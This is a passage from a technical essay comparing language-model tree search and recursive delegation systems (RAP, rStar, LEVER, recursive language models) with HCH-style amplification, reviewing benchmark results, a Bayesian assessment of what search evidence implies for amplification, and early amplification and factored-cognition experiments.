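RAP, the MCTS method described earlier, uses different kinds of action for different tasks. In block-stacking, an action moves a block, and in logic problems it selects a rule to apply. In mathematics, Hao and colleagues make each action a subquestion.

Suppose a bakery makes 12 trays of 20 rolls, sells three quarters of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of six. How many bags does it fill? The sub-questions on one path through the tree might be how many rolls the bakery made (240), how many were left (60) and how many bags those fill (10). Another path might begin with how many rolls two trays hold, which is easy to answer but doesn't help.

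Each state contains the values found so far. The model answers the next subquestion using those values and the full problem description, and the program adds the answer to the state. A single path is a small decomposition, in which the last answer depends on the earlier ones. But the tree contains many paths, and MCTS chooses between them, so the final answer doesn't use the intermediate answers from rejected paths.

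The reward for a subquestion combines two numbers:

r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α)

Here r₁ is the model's own rating of how helpful the subquestion is, r₂ is the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, asking how many rolls the bakery made might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for agreement, for a reward of 0.85. Asking about two trays might get 0.2 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.45. In RAP, that low reward counts against the path containing the question, whereas in HCH Hugh could ask the same pointless question, ignore the reply and lose only a little time.

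One RAP path still looks a lot like a transcript from Christiano's training scheme. The model proposes each subquestion after seeing the previous answers, as H does, whereas in Least-to-Most prompting the model writes all the subquestions at once. But in Christiano's scheme, X receives only the subquestion, and H writes one transcript instead of choosing the best of several.

*Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) introduced rStar, a later system for small language models that puts several kinds of step in the same tree. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, at each point the model can write a single reasoning step, ask a subquestion, rephrase the problem or answer an earlier subquestion again. MCTS treats all of these as competing moves, though only asking a subquestion introduces a new question.

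Small models are poor at judging unfinished solutions, so rStar gives no reward until a path reaches an answer. A second small model then receives the beginning of the solution and completes it. If both models reach the same answer, rStar keeps the path. On MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a majority vote among the search's answers gave 38.3% accuracy with Llama 3 8B, and using the second model raised this to 42.9%. With Phi-3 Mini, accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 48.6%.

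### Theorem provers with AND and OR nodes

In many theorem provers, both kinds of branch are explicit. In Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable proofs, a tactic is a command that replaces the current goal with new goals, or with none if it finishes the proof. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) defines a goal as solved if at least one tactic leaves nothing to prove or leaves only solved goals. For example, a prover could use induction or a proof by cases to show that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30. Either approach is enough, but induction requires proving both a starting case and a step from each number to the next.

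*NanoProof* (2026) uses the same structure but points out that a prover can't always separate the goals. Suppose it has to show that some even number is greater than 3. It could leave the number blank and set two goals, that the number is even and that it is greater than 3. Filling in 5 achieves the second goal but makes the first impossible. NanoProof therefore allows one node to hold several linked goals. Two copies of Hugh would have the same trouble if one were asked for an even number and the other for a number greater than 3, since they might reply with 2 and 5.

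*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger steps. A language-model agent writes a Lean proof that relies on lemmas it hasn't proved yet. Lean's kernel checks that the goal follows from those lemmas, and each lemma then becomes a new goal. The agent can also write a different decomposition of the same goal, so a goal is an OR node and a decomposition is an AND node.

The search estimates what each unfinished proof would cost and combines the estimates as AO* does. Suppose one decomposition needs two lemmas, estimated at 10 and 40 cents for a total of 50, and another needs a single lemma, estimated at 30 cents. The search starts with the single lemma. Failed attempts raise its estimate, and if it passes 50 cents, the search switches to the other decomposition, where it has to prove both lemmas.

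Classical AO* assumes that expanding a goal always gives the same result, but a language model may find a better decomposition on a second try. LEVER estimates the value of another try from its original prediction, V₀, and the results so far, v₁ to vₖ:

Ṽ = exp( (n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k) )

The original prediction counts as n results. Suppose the user wants short proofs and n = 1. If the model predicted 200 tokens for a lemma and its first proof took 800, the estimate for a new attempt is √(200 × 800) = 400 tokens. That is half the length of the existing proof, so the search may try the lemma again.

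The agent working on a lemma has its own conversation, but it is given much more context than a copy of Hugh would be. It receives an informal proof of the whole theorem, along with either a summary of the conversation that produced the lemma or, if that conversation is short, the full transcript.

Jain and colleagues tested LEVER on 80 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. With a budget of $3 per problem, it solved 96.3%, compared with 80.0% for an agent that used the same model in one long conversation. LEVER also cost less on average, at $0.95 compared with $1.44. They attribute the saving to shorter conversations, since LEVER read less than half as many input tokens. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from decomposition and how much from choosing among decompositions, because LEVER does both.

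Lean's kernel can also check that a set of lemmas is sufficient to prove a theorem before anyone proves the lemmas, and it checks the assembled proof at the end. In HCH, nobody can prove that the answers to Hugh's three subquestions about the flood barrier will be enough to answer the original question. Lean doesn't verify the agent's reports that a lemma is false, but a wrong report can only waste effort or cause the agent to miss a proof. It can't make a false theorem pass. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, value Lean for a similar reason. Their prover, AlphaProof, was inspired by AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Lean grounds its reasoning much as the rules of Go ground a game-playing program.

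### Agents that delegate to separate calls

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system whose structure is closer to HCH. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session and shows the main model only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, send pieces of it to separate model calls and combine the replies. Given thousands of survey responses to classify and count, for instance, the model could write a loop that classifies each response in a separate call, then total the results in Python.

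The model decides how to split the task, which it does not do in Graph of Thoughts. Each call has access only to the text passed to it. At a recursion depth of 1, these calls have to answer directly, but at greater depths they can write code and make further calls. Zhang and colleagues tested several depths on a task that requires comparing pairs of entries in a long list. The scores below are out of 100 and penalise missing and incorrect entries.

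| Main model | Model alone | Python, no delegation | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement came from the Python session, before any delegation. Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 but not Qwen3-Coder, which often wrote code with syntax errors. The separate calls made syntax errors too when they also had to write code. The test has only 20 questions, so small differences mean little.

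Performance also depended on how the problem was split. On a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% when it answered directly, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model given hints about how to decompose the problems. In the mathematics portion, recursion lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6% without hints but raised it to 32.0% with them. The ability to delegate therefore did not guarantee that the model would delegate well. HCH depends on the same skill, but a person chooses the subquestions.

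In the GPT-5 experiments, the separate calls went to a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rather than to copies of the main model. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses the same model throughout, which is more like HCH, but it focuses on a depth of 1.

Recursion depth makes a large difference in theory. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study a model that can call itself on a subtask, in a fresh context, and get back only the answer. They prove that with unlimited depth, calls that each read about S tokens can solve any problem that takes up to exponential time in S. This resembles Hubinger's result about weak HCH, and one of their proofs, like his, simulates a Turing machine. With a fixed limit on depth, the model can do no more than one that works in a single context and periodically summarises its notes. These theorems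 concern what some model could compute, and a trained model may fall well short.

Hiding the rest of the work from each call may also help. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that read the whole chain of reasoning with recursive models that read only the current subproblem. A model that sees everything can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that happened to match the answer in training. With enough data, this model caught up with the recursive model on problems like those in training, but its accuracy collapsed on somewhat longer problems, where the recursive model stayed accurate. The argument depends on a subproblem's description containing everything that determines its answer, which is easier to guarantee for a sum than for one of Hugh's subquestions.

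### Delegating a search

A model can carry out a search by delegating subproblems. Yang, Srebro and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model on satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet every condition on a list. The model sets one variable to true and passes the remaining problem to a fresh call. If the reply is yes, the original problem has a solution too. Otherwise, the model tries setting the variable to false.

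These two branches are alternatives when the answer is yes, because one solution is enough. But to justify a no, the model needs both replies, because both branches must fail. The trained model was right on 98% of easy problems and 95% of medium ones. On problems harder than any in its training, it was right 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

HCH doesn't require search, but a person inside it could use copies to search in the same way, for instance by asking one to prove a conjecture by induction and another to prove it by contradiction.

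### Four questions about a branch

In the table, a child is whatever the system creates at the next level down. Four questions help identify what a branch does. Is the child's question different from the parent's? Does the child receive the whole problem? Does the result use all the children's answers? Does the system use a score to choose one child?

| System | Different question? | Sees the whole problem? | All answers used? | Score picks a winner? |
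|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | No | Usually | No, one path | Yes |
| Basic HCH | Yes | No | Yes, the copy who asked reads them all | No |
| Graph of Thoughts (sorting) | Yes, a shorter list | No | One attempt from each half | Yes, at each step after the split |
| RAP (mathematics) | Yes | Yes | Only those on the chosen path | Yes |
| rStar | Only for some actions | Yes | Only those on the chosen path | Yes, through agreement with a second model |
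| HyperTree Proof Search and NanoProof | Yes | No, usually one goal | All goals left by the chosen tactic | Between tactics, never between required goals |
| LEVER | Yes | Yes, through the informal proof | All lemmas in the chosen decomposition | Yes, between decompositions |
| Recursive language models | Usually | Only if the parent passes it on | The parent's code decides | Not by default |
| Recursive satisfiability model | Yes, with one more variable set | Yes | One yes is enough, but a no needs both | No, the replies decide |

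No single criterion is enough to distinguish tree search from decomposition. RAP and the satisfiability model both give the child a different question, as decomposition does, but use their branches to explore alternatives, as tree search does. LEVER shows its agents the whole problem, but it requires a proof of every lemma in the decomposition it chooses.

The same software can also use search for one task and decomposition for the next. If a coding agent gives the same bug to three subagents and keeps the patch that passes the most tests, it is searching. If it asks one subagent to reproduce the bug and another to find which recent change caused it, then uses both reports to write the patch, it is delegating subquestions.

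## What the experiments on tree search measured

In 2023, language models using tree search solved puzzles that they almost never solved with a single chain of thought. But tree search differs from a single chain in several ways at once. It makes more attempts, uses an evaluator to choose between them, and may be able to backtrack. Later studies, which compared search with stronger alternatives or varied the evaluator's accuracy, found that search often added little unless the evaluator was very accurate.

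### The first results

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the first four tasks in the table. Hao and colleagues tested LLaMA-33B, a weaker model, on the other three. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that often need outside knowledge, and PrOntoQA requires the model to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules.

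| Task | One chain of thought | Several chains | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 4% | 9% by vote, 49% if any of 100 counts | 74% |
| Crosswords (words right) | 15.6% | Not tested | 60% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 86% | Not tested | 90% |
| StrategyQA | 82% | Not tested | 83% |
| Blocksworld, four-step plans | 2% | 7% if any of 10 counts | 88% |
| GSM8K, LLaMA-33B | 29.4% | 46.8% by vote of 10 | 51.6% |
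| PrOntoQA (answers) | 87.8% | 89.8% by vote of 20 | 94.2% |

### What helped in the Game of 24

The 100 test puzzles were fairly hard, judging by how long people take to solve them. More attempts account for part of tree search's gain. When Yao and colleagues generated 100 chains per puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any chain was right, the success rate rose from 4% to 49%. But that figure assumes a perfect way of picking out the right chain, and taking the most common answer gave only 9%. If every chain had an independent 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would have solved 98% of the puzzles rather than 49%, so GPT-4 must have had very little chance on many of them.

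Adding an evaluator helped more. Even at a width of one, search solved 45% of the puzzles, and a width of five raised that to 74%. The search was breadth-first, so it did not backtrack. The puzzle suits this kind of search because the first step matters a lot. About 60% of the single chains had failed after their first equation, whereas the search could compare several first equations before continuing. The search also used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

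Tree search solved more puzzles than the 100 chains while generating fewer tokens, about 5,500 per puzzle against 6,700, even though the chains had the benefit of perfect selection. This is the paper's best evidence for search. The cost is less clear, since the paper lists a higher price for search, $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47, despite listing fewer tokens of every kind.

With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, search solved only 19% of the puzzles, compared with 3% for a single chain. In a test that mixed the two models, search solved 64% with GPT-4 as the generator and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, and 31% with the roles swapped. Upgrading only the generator added 45 percentage points to the GPT-3.5 result, while upgrading only the evaluator added 12. Yao and colleagues conclude that generating good steps was the bottleneck. Evaluation may have been unusually easy here, because a few quick calculations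 are often enough to tell whether the remaining numbers can make 24.

### Crosswords and the smaller gains

Backtracking seems to have mattered more in the crosswords. Each puzzle had five words across and five down, and a depth-first search filled them in one at a time, for up to 100 steps. It got 60% of the words right and completed 4 of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% of the words right and completed one puzzle, but it also stopped after 20 steps, so it had fewer chances to find the right words.

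When Yao and colleagues turned off the evaluator's pruning, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, presumably because the search spent more of its 100 steps on dead ends. But the evaluator also pruned some correct answers because GPT-4 misclassified rare words. For example, it labelled "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search never solved. It returned only one of the four, because it always chose the deepest state it had explored as its final answer.

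Search added little on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. With search, the model answered four more questions correctly out of 100 on GSM8K and one more out of 100 on StrategyQA. It voted first on strategies and then on solutions, as it did with plans and passages in creative writing. Yao and colleagues did not compare this with an ordinary vote among several chains, so the extra attempts alone might explain the improvement. They attribute the small gain on StrategyQA to missing knowledge, which more reasoning can't supply.

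The creative writing task had no correct answer, so GPT-4 rated each passage for coherence from 1 to 10. Tree search averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought. Some of the paper's authors also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tree search passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. Both selection and revision helped. When GPT-4 wrote a passage directly and revised it up to five times, the average was 7.67, slightly above tree search. Revising the tree search passages raised their average to 7.91.

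### What helped in RAP

In Hao and colleagues' Blocksworld experiments, LLaMA-33B with 20 cycles of MCTS solved every problem that required two steps, 88% of those that required four and 42% of those that required six. With a single chain, it solved 17%, 2% and none. GPT-4, also using a single chain, solved 50%, 63% and 40%, so search let LLaMA-33B outperform a stronger model.

Extra attempts can't explain this. When Hao and colleagues sampled ten plans and counted a problem as solved if any plan worked, LLaMA-33B still solved only 7% of the four-step problems. The search also had a list of legal moves, which the single chains lacked, but the list was not enough on its own. Without any reward, the search succeeded only 2% of the time.

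The success rate depended heavily on how the search evaluated steps. The main experiments combined the model's probability for each move with the reward for meeting goal conditions. The probability alone gave a success rate of 46% and the reward alone gave 21%, but together they reached 88%. Also asking the model whether each step was correct raised this only slightly, to 91%. The reward came close to checking the answer directly, and the program gave a very large bonus to any plan that appeared to meet every condition.

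Search kept its advantage in a larger test with Llama-2 70B on problems of up to 12 steps. When the worked examples in the prompt had the same number of steps as the problem, search solved 65% overall and a single chain solved 8%. Without matching examples, search solved 51% overall but only 9% of the longest problems, while a single chain solved 5% overall.

In mathematics, almost four fifths of the improvement came from making extra attempts and voting among them. LLaMA-33B scored 29.4% on GSM8K with one chain and 46.8% with a vote among ten. Ten cycles of MCTS scored 48.6%, and pooling the answers from different cycles raised this to 51.6%. Even the remaining gain may not come from better use of computation, because a cycle of MCTS considers several subquestions at each step and so takes more work than a chain.

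Search helped somewhat more in logic, raising the share of completely correct proofs on PrOntoQA from 64.8% to 78.8%. Voting can't serve as a comparison here because each chain may contain a different proof.

An evaluator that works well for one task can make search worse on another. The reward that helped most in Blocksworld did not transfer well to mathematics, where adding the probability of each subquestion to the measure of agreement lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 42.3% with ten cycles.

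### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied the evaluator's accuracy directly. They had a small model, CodeLlama-13B, write database queries and short Python programs for mathematics problems. They compared tree search with two simpler methods. Re-ranking generates five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction repeatedly revises a program and uses the evaluator to check whether it has improved.

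To simulate evaluators of different quality, Chen and colleagues took an evaluator with access to the correct result and reversed its scores at random. When it gave the true score 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to outperform them. They conclude that tree search needs an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on re-ranking.

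The experiments also tested realistic evaluators with access to the results of running each program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two database benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and on GSM8K. The database rows use a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B as the realistic evaluator, and the GSM8K row uses GPT-3.5.

| Benchmark and evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
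| Spider, realistic | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Spider, perfect | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird, realistic | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| Bird, perfect | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, realistic | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, perfect | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

On Spider, a perfect evaluator barely improved re-ranking, probably because few of the remaining problems had a correct program among the five samples. Tree search could find correct programs beyond those five, but it needed a perfect evaluator to benefit from them. The apparent gains on GSM8K are less certain because tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues tested it on only 100 of the 500 problems, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

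A weak evaluator hurts tree search more than re-ranking because tree search uses the evaluator's scores to decide where to look next. If a wrong partial program gets a high score, the search keeps building on it and hardly explores anything else. In at least half the cases where re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, the search failed because the evaluator scored a wrong program above a right one.

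Even a perfect evaluator may give little guidance on intermediate steps. On Bird, every early step could score zero until the search happened to find a correct program, so the search had to choose among equally scored steps. This explained 12 of the 25 problems that iterative correction solved and tree search missed when both had a perfect evaluator.

The comparison also favored tree search in one way, because the methods did not get equal time. Tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods in the simulations. With the realistic evaluator on Bird, it averaged 266 seconds per question, compared with 16 for re-ranking, which could have used the extra time to generate many more programs.

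### More computation, or the same amount

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) later repeated the comparison using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a process reward model, an evaluator trained to score each step of a mathematical solution. Across 23 sets of problems, generating eight complete solutions and keeping the one with the best final score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and MCTS reached 71.2%. Neither was significantly different from 72.7%, even though both used more computation and generated considerably more text.

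At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the evaluator often failed to identify a correct answer among them. Its scores were also less reliable early in a solution, where they matter most to a search. The correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search that always extended the highest-scoring unfinished state did far worse than the other methods, at about 46%. MCTS did better partly because it used only the scores of finished solutions.

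Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model with one evaluator, but they expect the same result with any evaluator that has these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that a better evaluator could change the outcome.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking on its own by holding computation equal. They trained very small models on two puzzles, CountDown (like the Game of 24 but with varying targets) and Sudoku (with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in). For each puzzle, one model learned from records of a depth-first search, including its dead ends, and could backtrack within a single chain. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts, which a program checked.

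When both methods used the same number of arithmetic operations, the independent attempts did better on CountDown and backtracking did better on Sudoku. This fits the earlier results, where search succeeded without backtracking in the Game of 24 but relied on it in crosswords. In both Sudoku and crosswords, one wrong entry can spoil many later ones. But the comparison is loose, because Qin and colleagues trained their models on the puzzles and did not use a separate evaluator.

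On CountDown, the backtracking model learned the inefficient strategy of the search it copied and made many of the same mistakes, while the model that made independent attempts usually found a solution within ten. Writing out every step also wasted computation, and a backtracking model trained on shorter records of the search did about as well as independent attempts. Reinforcement learning then improved the backtracking models substantially, because they could discover better strategies than the ones they had copied. It made the independent-attempt models better on a single attempt but less effective over many.

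### Search inside one chain

Developers can now get much of the benefit of exploration from a model that reasons at length and backtracks within a single call. Failed attempts stay in the model's context, and no separate program decides which branch to continue.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing a model of this kind. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they prompted a model to tag its reasoning steps, then used MCTS to find answers, guided by a value model already trained to judge unfinished answers. They trained both models on the results and planned to repeat the process, much as AlphaGo Zero alternates between search and training.

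Two problems stopped this from scaling. A model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move, so the researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave it stuck on a mediocre solution. They also found it hard to train a value model that judged individual steps well enough for each round to improve on the last. They still concluded that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model is already available, and warned that their failed attempts don't prove the method can't work.

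DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning on questions whose answers it could check reliably. The resulting model, also called DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but lacks this training, scored 39.2%. R1 also learned to use more tokens on harder questions, from fewer than 100 on a question like 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems.

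Voting among many answers did not bring an ordinary model, GPT-4o, up to R1's level. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711. Voting among 16 answers hardly improved GPT-4o's score, even though it used more tokens in total than R1. On AIME, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning style, so this isn't a controlled test of long reasoning chains. It also compares long reasoning with voting rather than with tree search.

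Other methods can still improve on long reasoning alone. Voting raised R1's score on AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of its 64 attempts was right on 90% of the problems. Guo and colleagues suggest that MCTS could also complement long reasoning, but the improvement they report comes from voting.

Developers also use search in training, as in the loops modelled on AlphaGo Zero. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, runs MCTS during reinforcement learning, with up to 64 steps of 256 tokens each. Longer steps made the search less likely to find correct solutions. A slow search can still be worthwhile during training, because the trained model doesn't have to repeat it for every user.

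External search also remains useful when a program can check the result. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* reports that MCTS methods routinely gain 10–40% in mathematics and programming when a reliable check is available. But those gains are relative to greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by always choosing the most likely next token, so they include the benefit of making more attempts. The survey calls for researchers to report computation in a standard way. Theorem proving offers stronger evidence. In 2026, LEVER's search over proofs solved more problems than one long conversation with the same model and cost less on average.

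The success rates from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, and several of the later comparisons used small models. A useful test today would take a strong reasoning model and compare a longer chain of reasoning, several independent chains and an external search on the same compute budget. Search would have to beat both alternatives to justify its extra complexity.

### What the tasks have in common

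Nearly all of these tasks have an answer key or an easy way to check an answer. A program can calculate whether an expression equals 24, confirm that every block is in the right place or compare a database query's output with the correct output. Some searches used such information while they ran, as RAP did when it counted goal conditions. In others, researchers used it only afterwards to mark the answers. Qin and colleagues say they chose puzzles that are hard to solve but trivial to check, and leave tasks without an easy check to future work.

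Creative writing is the exception. The evidence for search on this task is GPT-4's ratings and the preferences of some of the authors, and repeated revision did about as well as search.

The problems are also small. A Game of 24 puzzle has four numbers and takes three steps, a crossword has ten clues, and the Blocksworld problems in RAP's main test had at most five blocks. Each state could therefore include either the whole problem or everything needed to finish it. None of these searches involved a problem too large to fit in a single node, where a node would have to work from only part of it.

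## How far search results bear on amplification, and what tests it directly

When tree search raises a model's score, the extra calls have helped on that task. Amplification by delegation also depends on extra calls helping, but it has several other requirements that search experiments rarely vary or measure.

### What amplification by delegation needs

For amplification to work on questions that nobody can check directly, five things have to hold:

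1. A person, or a model of one, can split hard questions into parts that a copy can answer without seeing the whole.
2. The copy who asked can combine the replies soundly without an answer key.
3. Errors don't build up as the tree gets deeper.
4. A model can learn to give the combined answers directly, and the cycle can repeat.
5. The final model keeps the aims of the person who split the questions.

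Christiano and colleagues point out that delegation only has to produce some improvement in any single round. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, their combined answer is still worth learning from, however inefficient the process. But the gain has to remain after distillation.

Search experiments provide almost no evidence about splitting a problem among separate solvers. Researchers vary the step size, width, search order and evaluator, but they rarely withhold information needed at a node. In a crossword, for example, a search fills in one grid, so each new word can use the letters already there. Ten people who each received one clue and no grid wouldn't have those letters, so the search's success wouldn't be evidence of how well they would do.

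Tree search also involves little recombination of sub-answers, because it chooses among attempts at the whole question. Researchers usually check the result against a known answer, which amplification must work without.

Some search experiments, such as Hao and colleagues' block-stacking tests, measure what happens as problems get longer. But in those tests, longer problems only added steps to a single attempt, and each new step could build on the state before it. In HCH, a mistake passes up through copies who see only the replies, so the damage depends on whether those copies notice it.

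Search results are most informative about amplification's training cycle, since AlphaGo Zero repeatedly trained its network to imitate the results of search, then searched again with the improved network. But game results corrected the network throughout, so AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show that the cycle would keep working without them.

A search experiment takes the person's aim as given. The designer supplies a score and measures how well the search does on that score or against an answer key. If the score is flawed, a harder search may exploit the flaw.

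### How much a search result should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule makes the inference explicit. Let A be the hypothesis that amplification by delegation works, and let E be a new experimental result. Then

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / [P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is someone's confidence in A before the result, and P(A | E) is what their confidence should be afterwards. P(E | A) and P(E | not A) are the chances of seeing the result if A is true and if it is false.

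Suppose someone is 50% confident that amplification works, and then reads that tree search improved a model's score on a set of puzzles. They would have given this result a probability of 0.9 if amplification works and 0.85 if it doesn't. The second probability is nearly as high because tree search on puzzles needs only a decent generator and evaluator. Their confidence should rise to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.425), or about 51%.

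Suppose they read that copies who saw only their own subquestions beat a single copy on hard questions. They might give this result a probability of 0.6 if amplification works and 0.15 if it doesn't. Their confidence that it works should then rise to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.075), or 80%. The table also includes two failures. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if amplification works | Probability if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards, from 50% |
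|---|---|---|---|
| Search improves the score | 0.9 | 0.85 | 51% |
| A search fails because its evaluator is poor | 0.5 | 0.52 | 49% |
| Delegation with isolated copies succeeds | 0.6 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Delegation with isolated copies fails | 0.4 | 0.85 | 32% |

How far a result moves confidence in amplification depends on the ratio between the probability of that result if amplification works and its probability if amplification doesn't. The ratio is only 1.06 for a search gain but 4 for the delegation success. The delegation success is therefore much stronger evidence, although delegation is less likely to succeed than search even if amplification works.

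Most failed searches are equally uninformative about amplification. Weak evaluators held back DeepSeek's and Chen and colleagues' searches, and they have little to do with whether Hugh can split a question. A complete absence of gains would be stronger evidence, but search has already helped on many tasks. Suppose the probability of a gain on at least one task were 0.9 if amplification works and 0.85 if it doesn't. Finding no gain would then have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.15, and would lower confidence in amplification from 50% to 40%.

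Many successful searches don't change much either. Twenty independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise confidence from 50% to about 76%, but the results aren't independent. Once someone knows a model can search one kind of checkable puzzle, they should expect it to manage similar puzzles whether or not amplification works.

A reader who gave the search gain a probability of only 0.6 if amplification doesn't work would move to 60%. To reach 80% from one search result, anyone would have to believe that the gain was four times as likely if amplification works than if it doesn't. That is hard to defend for a task like the Game of 24, where search can succeed without delegating anything.

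### The case for giving search more weight

A defender of the search evidence can reply that even these results were not guaranteed. Delegation would be hopeless if many calls to a model were no better than one, and search shows that extra calls can help. It also shows that models can sometimes judge unfinished work, which Hugh's copies must do when they decide whether a reply is useful. The loops modelled on AlphaGo Zero show that a model can learn to produce directly some of what a slower procedure found. Amplification in the broad sense, which includes delegation, needs all three.

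This is a good argument, and it explains why the search evidence has some value. Suppose someone in 2016 gave these shared requirements an 80% chance of holding and, if they held, gave delegation a 50% chance of meeting its remaining requirements. Their confidence in amplification would have been 40%. Learning that the shared requirements hold should raise it to 50%.

But no amount of further search evidence about the shared requirements can raise it above 50%. It would still be uncertain whether hard questions split into self-contained parts, whether the answers can be recombined without an answer key, and whether the result keeps the person's aims. The shared requirements are also less well established than the argument makes them seem. A model that recognises a dead end in the Game of 24 may not recognise a misleading reply about flood policy, and distillation has worked best where something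 outside the loop could correct it.

### Training on delegated answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the training cycle directly in 2018. They gave a model, X, five algorithmic tasks:

- work out where an item ends up after repeated reshuffling;
- find the value of a variable in a long series of definitions;
- add up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern;
- find the distance between two points in a network;
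- find the label attached to a group of connected points.

A hand-written program replaced the human expert, H. In the reshuffling task, a table lists where each of up to 64 items moves in one shuffle. To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, the program queries X for the item's position after six, then for where an item starting from that position would be after another six. It then looks up one more move in the table. X can answer the questions about six shuffles if it has already learned to handle three, and so on down to a single lookup, which always returns the correct answer.

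X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program, because H′, the model that learned to imitate it, did the rest of the splitting. The move to larger problems depended on how well X predicted the amplified answers, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

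The experiment therefore shows that the cycle can work without an external objective while it runs. It also provides a little evidence about depth. On the reshuffling task, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was on the level below, because each answer depended on several others being right. The loss was small, but these were exact questions that could be solved by a known method.

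Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn messy real-world splits. The copies of X also weren't isolated as HCH requires, because X could use the whole table when it answered a subquestion, while H and H′ never saw all of it. The hand-written program determined which answers were right, so there were no value judgments for training to distort.

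More recent work on AI agents suggests that repeated self-training can do harm. *ReSAIL* (2026) studies methods in which a model with access to privileged information teaches a version of itself, and the student then becomes the next teacher. With two existing methods, the model's average success with the privileged information fell over successive cycles. Amplification relies on delegated answers rather than privileged information, so this decline doesn't refute it, but amplification would have to avoid a similar problem. If each new model made worse use of its copies' replies, the next amplified system could be weaker even if the model did better when working alone.

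### People who each see part of a problem

Ought ran experiments with people to test factored cognition, the idea that complex thinking can be done in small, self-contained parts. Ought (2018) describes two programs for these experiments. Mosaic imposed a tree of questions and answers, while Relay let people choose how to divide the work.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report on the Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require code. Each programmer had ten minutes before handing the code and notes to the next. Working alone, one of them would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

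The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or about seven ten-minute turns per problem, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody corrected. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and a fairly large program in ten minutes.

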